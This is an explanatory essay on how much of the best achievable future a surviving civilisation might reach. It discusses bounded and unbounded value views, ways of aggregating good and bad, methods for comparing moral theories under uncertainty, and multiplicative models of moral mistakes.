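It is hard to find an alternative without serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. To see why, suppose someone is certain to get something good and is then offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the chance of success by 0.999 and makes the prize ten times better. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000. A person who thinks that each trade is an improvement must either accept the final gamble, which is reckless, or deny that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement, which is non-transitive.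 The only other option is to refuse one of the trades, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which is timid.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives more familiar examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

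Bounded views, on which value has a ceiling, are timid. Once value is near the ceiling, even an unlimited expansion of the good can add only a little, so a small extra risk outweighs it. To many people, timidity seems less bad than fanaticism. What a bounded view implies for F depends on what the ceiling applies to.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

If value has a ceiling, it most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. Forethought argues that this view is linear for practical purposes. The universe extends far beyond what we can observe and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can therefore change the total value only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range.

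Suppose that a universe containing x units of good has the value x/(x + 1), which can never exceed 1, and that humanity could create up to 100 units. If no other civilisation exists, creating 50 units gives a value of 0.980 and creating all 100 gives 0.990, so half as much good has 99% of the value. If other civilisations have already created a million units, creating 50 more adds 50.0025% as much value as creating 100 more, almost exactly the 50% that a linear view implies.

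The result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the value of the universe is instead 1 − e⁻ˣ, which flattens much more abruptly. With a million units from elsewhere, humanity's contribution is minute, but its first 50 units still add over 99.99% as much value as all 100, however many aliens there are. F depends only on this ratio, so a view with this curve remains easygoing about scale. A universal ceiling therefore does not automatically lead to near-linearity, though this view implies that nothing humanity does in a crowded universe matters much, which few people would like.

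Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result for average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that N individuals exist whatever we do, with average wellbeing c. If we add n people with average wellbeing w, the overall average changes by

n(w − c) / (N + n)

When N is much larger than n, the denominator of this fraction hardly changes as n grows, so adding twice as many people makes almost twice the difference. Tarsney and Thomas show that the same is true of variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value as the population grows.

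Tarsney and Thomas also estimate N. On deliberately low assumptions, 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years, compared with about 10¹¹ humans. These numbers are large enough to affect how an average utilitarian should think about many of today's choices, but too small to determine F. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² century-long lives, far more than either animal total. The argument about F therefore needs a very large population of aliens, which may exist but has not been observed.

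An average utilitarian could ignore both animals and aliens by counting only individuals their choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the attractive idea of making the world better, full stop. They also show that this approach sets people with identical values against each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each average over everyone who lives after their choice. Alice first creates either someone with wellbeing 0, who will die before Bob's turn, or someone with wellbeing −1, who will live after it. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

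If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob will leave that person out of his average and create the one at 6, which gives Alice an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will do better by creating the three at 5, which gives both an average of 3.5. So Alice chooses to create the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which would give Alice an average of 3.75 and Bob an average of 5.

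### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Another option is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. If the ceiling is very high, the reachable galaxies are too few to bring us near it, so the view is again linear in practice. If it is low enough to fit common intuitions, common-sense utopia can score well.

For example, we can measure good in units of one common-sense utopia around one star and give x units the value 1 − 2⁻ˣ. One utopia then scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and ten score about 0.999. This value system is timid, in that someone who already has ten utopias would refuse to expand to every reachable star if the attempt carried a 0.2% risk of extinction, since that would lower the expected value to 0.998.

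Views about the difference we make also conflict with a principle called stochastic dominance. If one plan gives the universe at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some, then it should be the better plan. Suppose that a coin toss has decided whether aliens create 10 units of value or none, and that humanity can choose between two plans without knowing the result:

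- The cautious plan adds 4 units whatever the aliens have done, so the universe ends up with 4 or 14.
- The bold plan adds 15 units if the aliens have created nothing and destroys 5 if they have created 10, so the universe ends up with 15 or 5.

The bold plan offers an even chance of 5 or 15 and the cautious plan an even chance of 4 or 14, so the bold plan is clearly better for the universe. But suppose the difference humanity makes counts for at most 10. The cautious plan then scores 4, and the bold plan scores the average of 10 and −5, or 2.5. Someone with this view would choose the cautious plan, even though it is worse for the universe. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that this happens when people combine a natural kind of difference-making preference with risk aversion. It can also lead to collective defeat, where people who each follow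 such preferences make the world worse together. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues grant that wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better are not strictly inconsistent.

*Better difference-making views* defends the approach by changing how to measure a difference. It proposes sorting each plan's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Without humanity, the universe in the example has 0 or 10 units. The bold plan's sorted outcomes, 5 and 15, are each 5 higher, while the cautious plan's are each 4 higher, so the bold plan wins, as it should. The post also recommends not treating inaction as the only benchmark. However, most of these changes allow the comparison between two options to depend on whether a third is available. An estimator who adopted one might have to rescore common-sense utopia whenever a new possibility was discovered.

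### Adding up the good and the bad

Large civilisations will probably contain some misery, so a bounded view also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. One method is to apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and then subtract. The other is to subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the curve to what is left. Forethought calls these separate and joint aggregation. With v for the curve, g for the amount of good and b for the amount of bad, they are

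separate: v(g) − v(b)

joint: v(g − b)

This form of the separate rule treats good and bad symmetrically. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad scores 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 under separate aggregation and v(9) = 0.998 under joint aggregation. A smaller future with 5 units of good and no bad scores 0.969 under both, so it ranks above the larger future under separate aggregation but below it under joint aggregation.

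The gap becomes extreme at cosmic scale. Suppose people settle all 10²² star systems and life is splendid in all but one, where it is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Under separate aggregation, that one system halves the value of the whole future. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth today, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four-millionths of a cent. The table compares four futures, all of which use their good star systems as well as possible.

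| Future | Linear | Low ceiling, separate | Low ceiling, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of all reachable stars good, the rest empty | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except one bad star system | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60% good, 40% bad | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Here, one part in 10²² could mean a hundred billion people living in misery, and a defender of separate aggregation can fairly say that they should weigh heavily. It is harder to defend the claim that they cancel half of everything good in 20 billion galaxies. The problem is worse for value systems that are easier to satisfy. If common-sense utopia scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, a single equally bad star system subtracts 0.8.

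Forethought also thinks that badness should have no meaningful limit. If it had one, then in a world already full of misery, people who aggregate separately would accept any amount of further suffering in return for a little happiness. But if each bad star system subtracts 0.5, two of them cancel all the good in the reachable universe and a third makes the future worse than extinction. Separate aggregation therefore makes expansion dangerous, because a civilisation with more star systems has more places where something can go badly wrong. Common-sense utopia still does well, so not every good future is hard to reach.

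Joint aggregation is the easygoing option, but in the last row of the table it gives a perfect score to a future in which 40% of all inhabited systems are miserable. It also allows what Forethought calls scale tipping. If a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by happy galaxies, the total is 0, which is no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star, a change nobody could notice, raises the score to 0.5, the edge of mostly great.

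Joint aggregation without a floor can also imply that extinction is better than survival. If the worst feasible future scores −10,000, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of ending up there cancels the value of reaching the best feasible future in every other case. Forethought notes that extinction might still not be better if aliens would take our place and were more likely than us to create something terrible.

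### How many plausible views are fussy?

Forethought calls a view fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on it (below 1%, say) when nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. It concludes that most plausible views are fussy. On linear views, a future is mostly great only if almost all resources are put to almost exactly the right use, and putting a ceiling on the universe's value changes this little. On views that aggregate goods and bads separately, a mostly-great future must contain almost nothing bad. The views that avoid fussiness aggregate goods and bads jointly and put a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes. Forethought describes these as a narrow slice of the possible views, with serious problems of their own.

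Easygoing views are a narrow slice of the possible views, but they may still deserve a large share of anyone's confidence. They fit the judgement that common-sense utopia for certain is better than a slim chance of something grander, which many people are surer of than of any theory. Forethought agrees that the opposite judgement seems bizarre, but suggests that the attraction of easygoing views may partly be an illusion like the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people who get what they wanted to start wanting more. If the inhabitants of common-sense utopia would soon see how much better things could be, it may seem nearly perfect to us only because we are so far from it. That is a fair reason to be wary of the intuition, but the treadmill might equally distort the inhabitants' judgement, since people can grow dissatisfied with things that are excellent.

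Variable-value views can avoid scale tipping. In one version, which Tarsney and Thomas discuss, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by a number that rises with population size towards a ceiling. When a million miserable galaxies balance the happy ones, the average is zero, and one more happy star system hardly changes it, so the score stays near zero. Because the ceiling is low, common-sense utopia need not lose much for being small. To stay easygoing, the view must apply only to what humanity affects, because otherwise a large enough alien population makes it linear again. Even then, it is easygoing only about population size. If future minds could be ten times as happy as the people in common-sense utopia, that utopia scores at most 0.1 unless wellbeing has a low ceiling too.

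Views on which value keeps growing, but ever more slowly, also deserve more attention than they get. Forethought sets them aside because they share the faults of both linear and bounded views, including fanaticism. Suppose the value of humanity's future grows with the logarithm of the number of good star systems, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Common-sense utopia then scores only about 0.014, but an ideal Milky Way scores about 0.53, enough to count as mostly great. On a linear view, the same Milky Way scores one part in 20 billion.

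F need not be tiny on a fussy view. On a linear view, a civilisation that settled every reachable galaxy and used each one 40% as well as possible would score 0.4. If every surviving civilisation did this, no future would be mostly great and the view would count as extremely fussy, but F would still be 0.4. F depends on how far typical futures fall short of the best, as well as on how few come close to it.

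## Combining value systems when you do not know which is right

Different value systems will usually give different values of F. Someone unsure which system is right may want to average these values, weighting each by their credence (degree of confidence) in the system behind it. With equal credence in a linear view on which F is 0.001 and an easygoing view on which it is 0.8, the average is about 0.4. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on both views, and nothing in either view supports that assumption.

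### What an average assumes

The scale from 0 to 1 shows how futures compare within a view, but not how an improvement according to one view compares with an improvement according to another. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by 100 would leave its ranking of gambles unchanged, but would change the average across views.

Let p be the credence in a view, f the score of some future on that view, and k the size of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, measured on a scale that all the views share. The combined score is

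(p₁k₁f₁ + p₂k₂f₂ + …) / (p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + …)

A simple average sets every k to 1 and gives a combined F of 0.4. If the gap is 100 times as large on the linear view as on the easygoing one, the combined F is about 0.009.

Someone torn between two moral theories needs to know which would be worse to follow by mistake, but neither theory contains the answer. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with a choice that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. A total utilitarian should go ahead because total wellbeing would double, but an average utilitarian should not.

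### A safe option and a bold one

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on the shared scale. They imagine someone with equal credence in three utilitarian views. One has no limits on value, one has both a ceiling and a floor, and one has a ceiling but no floor. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, the other two futures in the example score as follows:

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
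|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 |
| Ceiling only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

The simple average for common-sense utopia is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533

So a 54% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be very slightly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The unbounded view barely affects this figure. Replacing its 0.0001 with the 10⁻²² that a linear view strictly implies would still give 0.533.

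Now suppose this person must choose between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Counting eutopia as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future gives these expected scores:

| Option | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
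|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −332.7 |

When the three views are averaged, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, entirely because of the ceiling-only view, where a 10% chance of −10,000 outweighs everything else. Without that view, the averages are 0.41 for safety and 0.6 for upside, so the order reverses. But a credence of only 1 in 5,000 in the ceiling-only view, with the rest split equally between the other two, puts safety ahead again, so the view would decide the choice even for someone 99.98% sure it is false.

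### Other ways to build a shared scale

One can also equalise the whole range from the worst feasible future to the best across value systems, rather than only the gap between extinction and the best. On the ceiling-only view that range is 10,001 points, so the step from extinction to the best feasible future becomes tiny after rescaling, and the dystopia no longer dominates the total. The upside-focused option then ranks first. Equalising the gap between the worst feasible future and extinction gives the same ranking.

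Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range methods because of cases like Sophie's. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. On the absolutist view, almost every act is either fully permissible or fully forbidden, so a single lie falls from the top of that view's range to the bottom. Equalising the ranges therefore makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The method implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

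Forethought has a different objection, which also counts against the simple average. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Suppose someone at the time was deciding whether to protect a single good star system. On an unbounded view, the discovery makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future must still score 1, the star system's score falls to less than a billionth of what it was. On a view with a low ceiling, its score hardly changes. The unbounded view would therefore have almost no influence on the decision, although the star system is worth exactly as much on that view as before. It would be absurd for a view on which size matters to count for less because more turns out to be at stake. Any method that ties the scale to the best or worst feasible future has this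 fault.

Variance normalisation instead gives every theory the same spread of scores across outcomes, with each outcome weighted by a fixed prior probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend it with a "principle of equal say", which requires theories with equal credence to have equal influence. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on any choice, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of uniform scores. They show that this amounts to measuring the standard deviation if distance is defined in the ordinary geometric way. Other definitions of distance lead to other methods, including range normalisation, so the proof does not establish that variance normalisation is the right method. They also recommend fixing the scale once for all decisions, because someone who resets it for each set of options can end up choosing A over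 B, B over C and C over A.

In Forethought's calculation, equalising variance makes the two options look about equally good, with safety slightly ahead. But the result is sensitive to the prior. If the prior gives the best feasible future 1%, common-sense utopia 49%, the worst feasible future 1% and extinction the rest, the upside-focused option comes out well ahead. If the worst feasible future gets only 0.01%, the standard deviation on the ceiling-only view falls from about 995 to 100, so a 10% chance of dystopia counts ten times as much and safety comes out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* expresses doubt that there is a principled way to choose such a prior.

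The last method compares views in pairs, using judgements they share. On both the unbounded and the ceiling-only view, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, without limit, so it is natural to treat a given amount of suffering as equally bad on both. Forethought supports this by imagining that the ceiling on good things is lowered until only suffering matters. A utilitarian and someone who cares only about suffering could plausibly still agree on how bad suffering is. The ceiling-only and ceiling-and-floor views match wherever outcomes are better than extinction, so one can treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on both. Together, these two comparisons put all three views on one scale.

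With the numbers above, the worst feasible future is now −10,000 on the unbounded view as well as the ceiling-only view. The best feasible future is therefore worth 10,000 on the unbounded view but only 1 on the other two. The upside-focused option wins by a wide margin.

The next table shows the results of applying each method to the example, rescaled so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The variance rows use the two priors just described.

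| What the method equalises | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Variance, worst future at 1% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Variance, worst future at 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Shared judgements, in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The person's credences and the three views are the same in every row, yet the score of common-sense utopia varies by a factor of about 2,000.

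### Whether unbounded views should weigh more

Forethought considers variance and pairwise comparison the most plausible methods. Under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should have more influence than their credence alone would give them, at least when every option is better than extinction. Since unbounded views are fussy, a future like common-sense utopia will have a low combined score even for someone who gives bounded views most of their credence.

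The restriction to options better than extinction matters because the ceiling-only view can determine the outcome when dystopia is possible. It does so in the fourth row of the table, even though the gap is about four times as large on the unbounded view as on the ceiling-and-floor view.

The pairwise method can also produce a kind of fanaticism about theories. Suppose common-sense utopia is equally good in absolute terms on a linear view, where it scores 10⁻²², and on an easygoing view, where it scores 0.8. The gap between extinction and the best feasible future must then be 8 × 10²¹ times as large on the linear view. A person with one-in-a-billion credence in the linear view would have to score common-sense utopia at about 10⁻¹³, almost as if the easygoing view did not exist. Some people will accept this as part of taking high stakes seriously. Others will see it as a reason to equalise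 the theories' influence. Critics of equalising object that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if little is at stake on a theory, the calculation should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how they really compare.

Forethought raises a further objection to its own conclusion. Suppose advocates of a linear view and of a low-ceiling view had to divide influence before learning how large their universe was. The linear advocates would gladly give up all their influence in small universes for more in enormous or infinite ones, where nearly all the value they care about would be. If our reachable universe is small by that standard, they would have traded away their influence here. But nobody actually made this bargain, and its outcome depends on what sizes of universe the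 bargainers would have thought possible.

Theories may also share too few judgements for the pairwise method to compare many of them. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes comparing only theories that share strong enough principles. Two kinds of utilitarianism might qualify, but a utilitarian and a Kantian theory may share no such principles. Many theories also lack the numerical scores that all these methods need.

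### Doing without a shared scale

The simplest way to avoid comparisons is to act on the theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. The answer then depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets 9%, so egoism is the most credible theory. Under this rule, the person should act as an egoist despite being 90% sure that egoism is false.

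Newberry and Ord prefer an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. In the example, if nobody bargained, safety would win with probability 2/3 and upside with probability 1/3. That lottery is worth about 0.23 on the unbounded view, 0.71 on the ceiling-and-floor view and −332.6 on the ceiling-only view. Suppose someone proposes a third option, with a 70% chance of eutopia and a 30% chance of extinction, which is worth 0.7 on every view. Delegates for the unbounded and ceiling-only views would gain a great deal from this compromise, and delegates for the ceiling-and-floor view would lose almost nothing.

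*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) also treats moral uncertainty as a negotiation. In its example, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create new people. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Representatives of both theories would rather she bought malaria nets, so bargaining leads her to do that without any comparison of how much is at stake on each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues think moral uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty because rival moral theories may have no common unit of value, whereas a gambler can count every outcome in dollars.

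Bargaining gives theories with tiny credence less power than averaging does. In a parliament of 5,000 delegates, a single delegate could not control the choice between safety and upside, though that delegate might trade away their votes on every other issue to influence it. But a parliament chooses between options without measuring how good they are, so it cannot produce a combined value of F.

### What to report

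It is most useful to publish one value of F for each value system, along with the estimator's credence in each system. For the safety-focused option, which has a 95% chance of survival, F is about 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.81 on both bounded views. A simple average gives 0.56, which is not close to the figure on any of the three views, while pairwise comparison gives 0.05. Readers with the separate figures can combine them either way or leave them separate.

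Anyone who needs a single number should say how they set the shared scale and show the result on at least one other scale. They should also list the futures worse than extinction separately, with their probabilities, because a small change in how much those futures count can reverse the result. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warned against drawing practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty, partly because there is more than one reasonable way to compare theories. This is a reason to look for improvements that need no such comparison. For example, converting half of the upside-focused option's chance of dystopia into a chance of extinction raises its score on all three views.

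## Modelling how a surviving civilisation loses value

Someone who has settled on a value system still has to forecast what a surviving civilisation will do. One approach is to list the serious moral mistakes it could make, estimate how likely each one is and how much value it would remove, and combine the results. The forecast assumes that future people try no harder than people do today to find out what is best and bring it about. They may well try harder, and so achieve a near-best future even if few possible futures are that good, but that possibility needs separate treatment.

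### Mistakes that could go unnoticed

Forethought looks for mistakes that could persist in a rich world where nearly everyone gets what they want, such as common-sense utopia. One example is mistreating digital minds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, because they could reproduce faster than humans, use less energy and travel between stars more easily. If the law made them property, their lives might be much worse than they could have been, even if none of them suffered. They might never complain, because AI companies would have a reason to train them not to ask for rights. On some moral views, ceasing to run a digital mind also counts as a death, and on others, owning one is wrong even if it enjoys its work.

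A civilisation could also give digital minds too many rights. If each of them had a vote, their fast-growing population would soon hold almost all political power. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might then consider nearly all of the future's value lost.

A civilisation could also lose most of the value through its view of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Such views include the total view, variable-value views and critical-level views, which count only the wellbeing above some positive level and subtract the shortfall of anyone below it. Suppose a civilisation can support either 1 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 10, where any life above 0 is worth living. In the table, the world that each view ranks higher scores 1. The critical level is 15, and the variable-value view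 multiplies average wellbeing by n/(n + 1), where n is the population in billions.

| View | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.1 | 1 |
| Critical-level | 1 | −5.9 |
| Variable-value | 1 | 0.2 |

The small world loses 90% of the achievable value on the total view, and the large world is far worse than extinction on the critical-level view. The inhabitants of either world might not notice anything wrong, because they are all glad to be alive and the people missing from the small world cannot object. A future society could not settle the matter by looking for a theory that everyone finds acceptable, because philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics meets every condition that seems obvious.

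Short lives raise a similar problem. Digital minds might exist only long enough to perform one task. If such a life is happy but contains less wellbeing than the critical level, adding it makes the world better on the total view but worse on a critical-level view.

A civilisation could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience matters, preference theorists think what matters is getting what you want, and objective-list theorists include goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the three theories mostly agree in practice, because health, money and education help people on all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points but can go anywhere beyond them. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would face choices far from the familiar cases, where the theories could disagree sharply.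 It might fill the galaxies with minds in constant bliss that know nothing and have no friends, which would be nearly worthless on an objective-list theory. If hedonism is true, a civilisation of scholars, artists and friends might be wasting resources that could have supported far more bliss.

Almost all the resources anyone could use are outside the solar system, so dividing them badly could lose more value than any mistake on Earth. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that the rule will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a star system holds it indefinitely. A few owners might then decide what happens to nearly everything. Equal shares would avoid this, but many star systems would go to people who have no use for them and, if trade were limited, would be wasted. Some environmentalists would rather keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which people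 who prefer flourishing lives to barren rock would see as an enormous loss.

A free society might also tolerate some suffering, because preventing it would mean interfering in people's lives. Suppose 99% of lives are good and 1% are bad, and a bad life counts w times as much as a good one. If a future with only good lives scores 1, this one scores 0.99 − 0.01w. The score is 0.98 if w is 1, 0.49 if w is 50, and slightly below zero if w is 100. So two people who agree on every fact about this society could still disagree about whether it is nearly perfect or worse than extinction, because they weigh bad lives differently.

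Forethought lists many more possibilities. Governments might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as they ban most recreational drugs now. A civilisation might fill space with copies of the single best life. That could be ideal on the total view, but Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes a view of MacAskill's on which further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. Impatience could also lose a great deal of value. Someone in 2100 who discounts each year by 2% would accept a gain of one unit the next year in return for losing half a unit every year from 2300 onwards, because the discounted losses add up to only about 0.44. Over a million years, the undiscounted losses would total about 500,000 units.

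### Whether today's world is already a catastrophe

People with very different outlooks believe that humanity is already making mistakes on this scale. Many religious people think that most of the world follows the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species and ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. Forethought emphasises the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Each of these views implies that the world has lost a significant part of its potential value, but not that it is worse than extinction or even getting worse.

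Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably doing something terrible even if nobody can say what. Nearly every past society had serious moral blind spots. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. There are also a great many ways to be wrong. Someone who is 95% confident about each of 15 independent moral questions should put the chance of being right about all of them at only

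0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

A society can err in either direction on many questions, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Williams was writing about serious wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility, whereas Forethought uses "moral catastrophe" for any sufficiently large loss of value.

These arguments make it likely that a society is getting at least one important thing wrong, but they don't show whether a much richer society would do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the optimistic view with someone who has chronic pain but is otherwise content. Their life is going badly now, but a cure would bring it close to ideal. A richer society could plausibly end deaths from preventable diseases, and might replace factory farming. It seems much less likely to settle disagreements about abortion or God.

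The probability of a mistake also says little about F without its cost. Suppose that an error on any of the 15 questions destroys 90% of the remaining value. Each question then leaves, on average,

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955

of the value, and all 15 together leave 0.955¹⁵, or about 0.50. If there are only five questions but an even chance of error on each, the expected share is 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. In both cases a future with no errors is common enough to count as the best feasible one, so these figures are values of F. The shorter list gives a value ten times lower.

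### Multiplying the factors

Forethought uses a similar model in which a civilisation can get each question partly right. The value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors might include the treatment of digital minds and population ethics. A civilisation that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the value of its future is only 0.021.

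Since each factor averages 1/2 and the factors are independent, the expected value is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.031 with five factors. Half of all futures then score below 0.01 and three-quarters below 0.034, so most do worse than the average.

To turn the expected value into F, an estimator divides it by the value of the best feasible future. The chance that a future is worth more than x is

1 − x(1 + t + t²/2! + … + tᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!)

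where t = −ln x. With five factors, this chance is 1 in 10,000 when x is about 0.641. So

F = 0.03125 / 0.641 ≈ 0.049

The table takes the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future, as Forethought's definition does. Forethought's illustration uses the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48 and would make F about 0.065.

| Number of factors | Expected value | Best feasible value | F |
|---|---|---|---|
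| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

The result for five factors is close to MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. The match only weakly supports either figure, because the model doesn't determine how many factors there are, and MacAskill's estimate also allows for people who deliberately pursue what is best.

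In the model, a civilisation can do well on most things and still lose nearly all the value it could have had. How low F goes depends on the assumptions that the factors multiply, that they are independent, that none is negative, and that a score near 0 is as likely as a score near 1. The last assumption matters a great deal. If each of the five factors fell between 0.5 and 1, so that no single mistake could remove more than half the value, F would be about 29%.

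Forethought finds some support for a multiplicative model in everyday life. Personal wealth is roughly lognormal, the distribution that results when many independent influences multiply. Someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression may also have wellbeing closer to a typical person's than to that of the most fortunate people. But a typical life is worth much more than nothing, so this example suggests that one serious failure removes much of the value, not that it removes nearly all.

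### When the same people decide everything

The factors are unlikely to be independent, because the same institutions will probably settle many of these questions. At the other extreme, if all five factors always took the same value u, the future would be worth u⁵, which averages 1/6. The best feasible future would be worth almost exactly 1, so F would be about 17%. The chance of a mostly-great future would rise from 0.6% to 13%, although the average score on each factor would still be 0.5.

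The quality of a civilisation's institutions could make the factors correlated. Leaders humble enough to listen to arguments about digital minds would probably also handle population ethics and the division of space better. Forethought suggests that better voting methods and AI advisers could improve many decisions too. A dictator who silences critics, however, is likely to get many things wrong at once.

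Forethought concludes that it can be better for one decision-maker to settle every question, even one who is expected to do somewhat worse on each. In the five-factor model, if one ruler determines every factor and all the scores are 20% lower, the future's expected value is 0.8⁵/6, or about 0.055, compared with 0.031 when the factors are independent. But the chance of a future worth less than 0.001 rises from 18% to 31%. Forethought also warns that people who gain power may use it less nobly than they expect, and that anyone trying to empower responsible leaders may fail to identify them.

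F can be misleading when the factors are partly correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five factors move together, and that otherwise they are independent. Compared with full independence, the expected value rises by over 40%, from 0.031 to 0.045. But the value of the best feasible future rises proportionally more, from 0.64 to 0.995, so F falls from 4.9% to 4.5%. As a share of the original best feasible future, the expected value rises from 4.9% to 7.0%.

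### Futures worse than extinction

The model gives every surviving civilisation a positive score. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, James Brobin questioned the assumption that the future will be good by default. Brobin reasoned that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average.

The model can accommodate this objection if one factor, such as the quality of lives, can fall below zero while the others stay positive. Scale then makes bad futures worse. If every factor could be negative, two negative factors would multiply to a positive number, and a civilisation that made two horrific mistakes could score well. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 1 and the other four factors are unchanged, the expected value halves and F falls to about 2.5%. If quality ranges from −1 to 1, F is zero, which matches Brobin's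 neutral expectation. Choosing the range requires a judgement about how bad lives could be and how often.

### The number of factors

The number of factors depends on who writes the list. Someone could split the treatment of digital minds into their welfare and their legal rights. If both were ordinary factors between 0 and 1, the list would grow from five factors to six and F would fall to 3.2%, though the world would be no different. To keep the expected value the same, the two new factors would each have to average about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Similarly, a hundred factors that average 0.966 give the same expected value as five that average 0.5.

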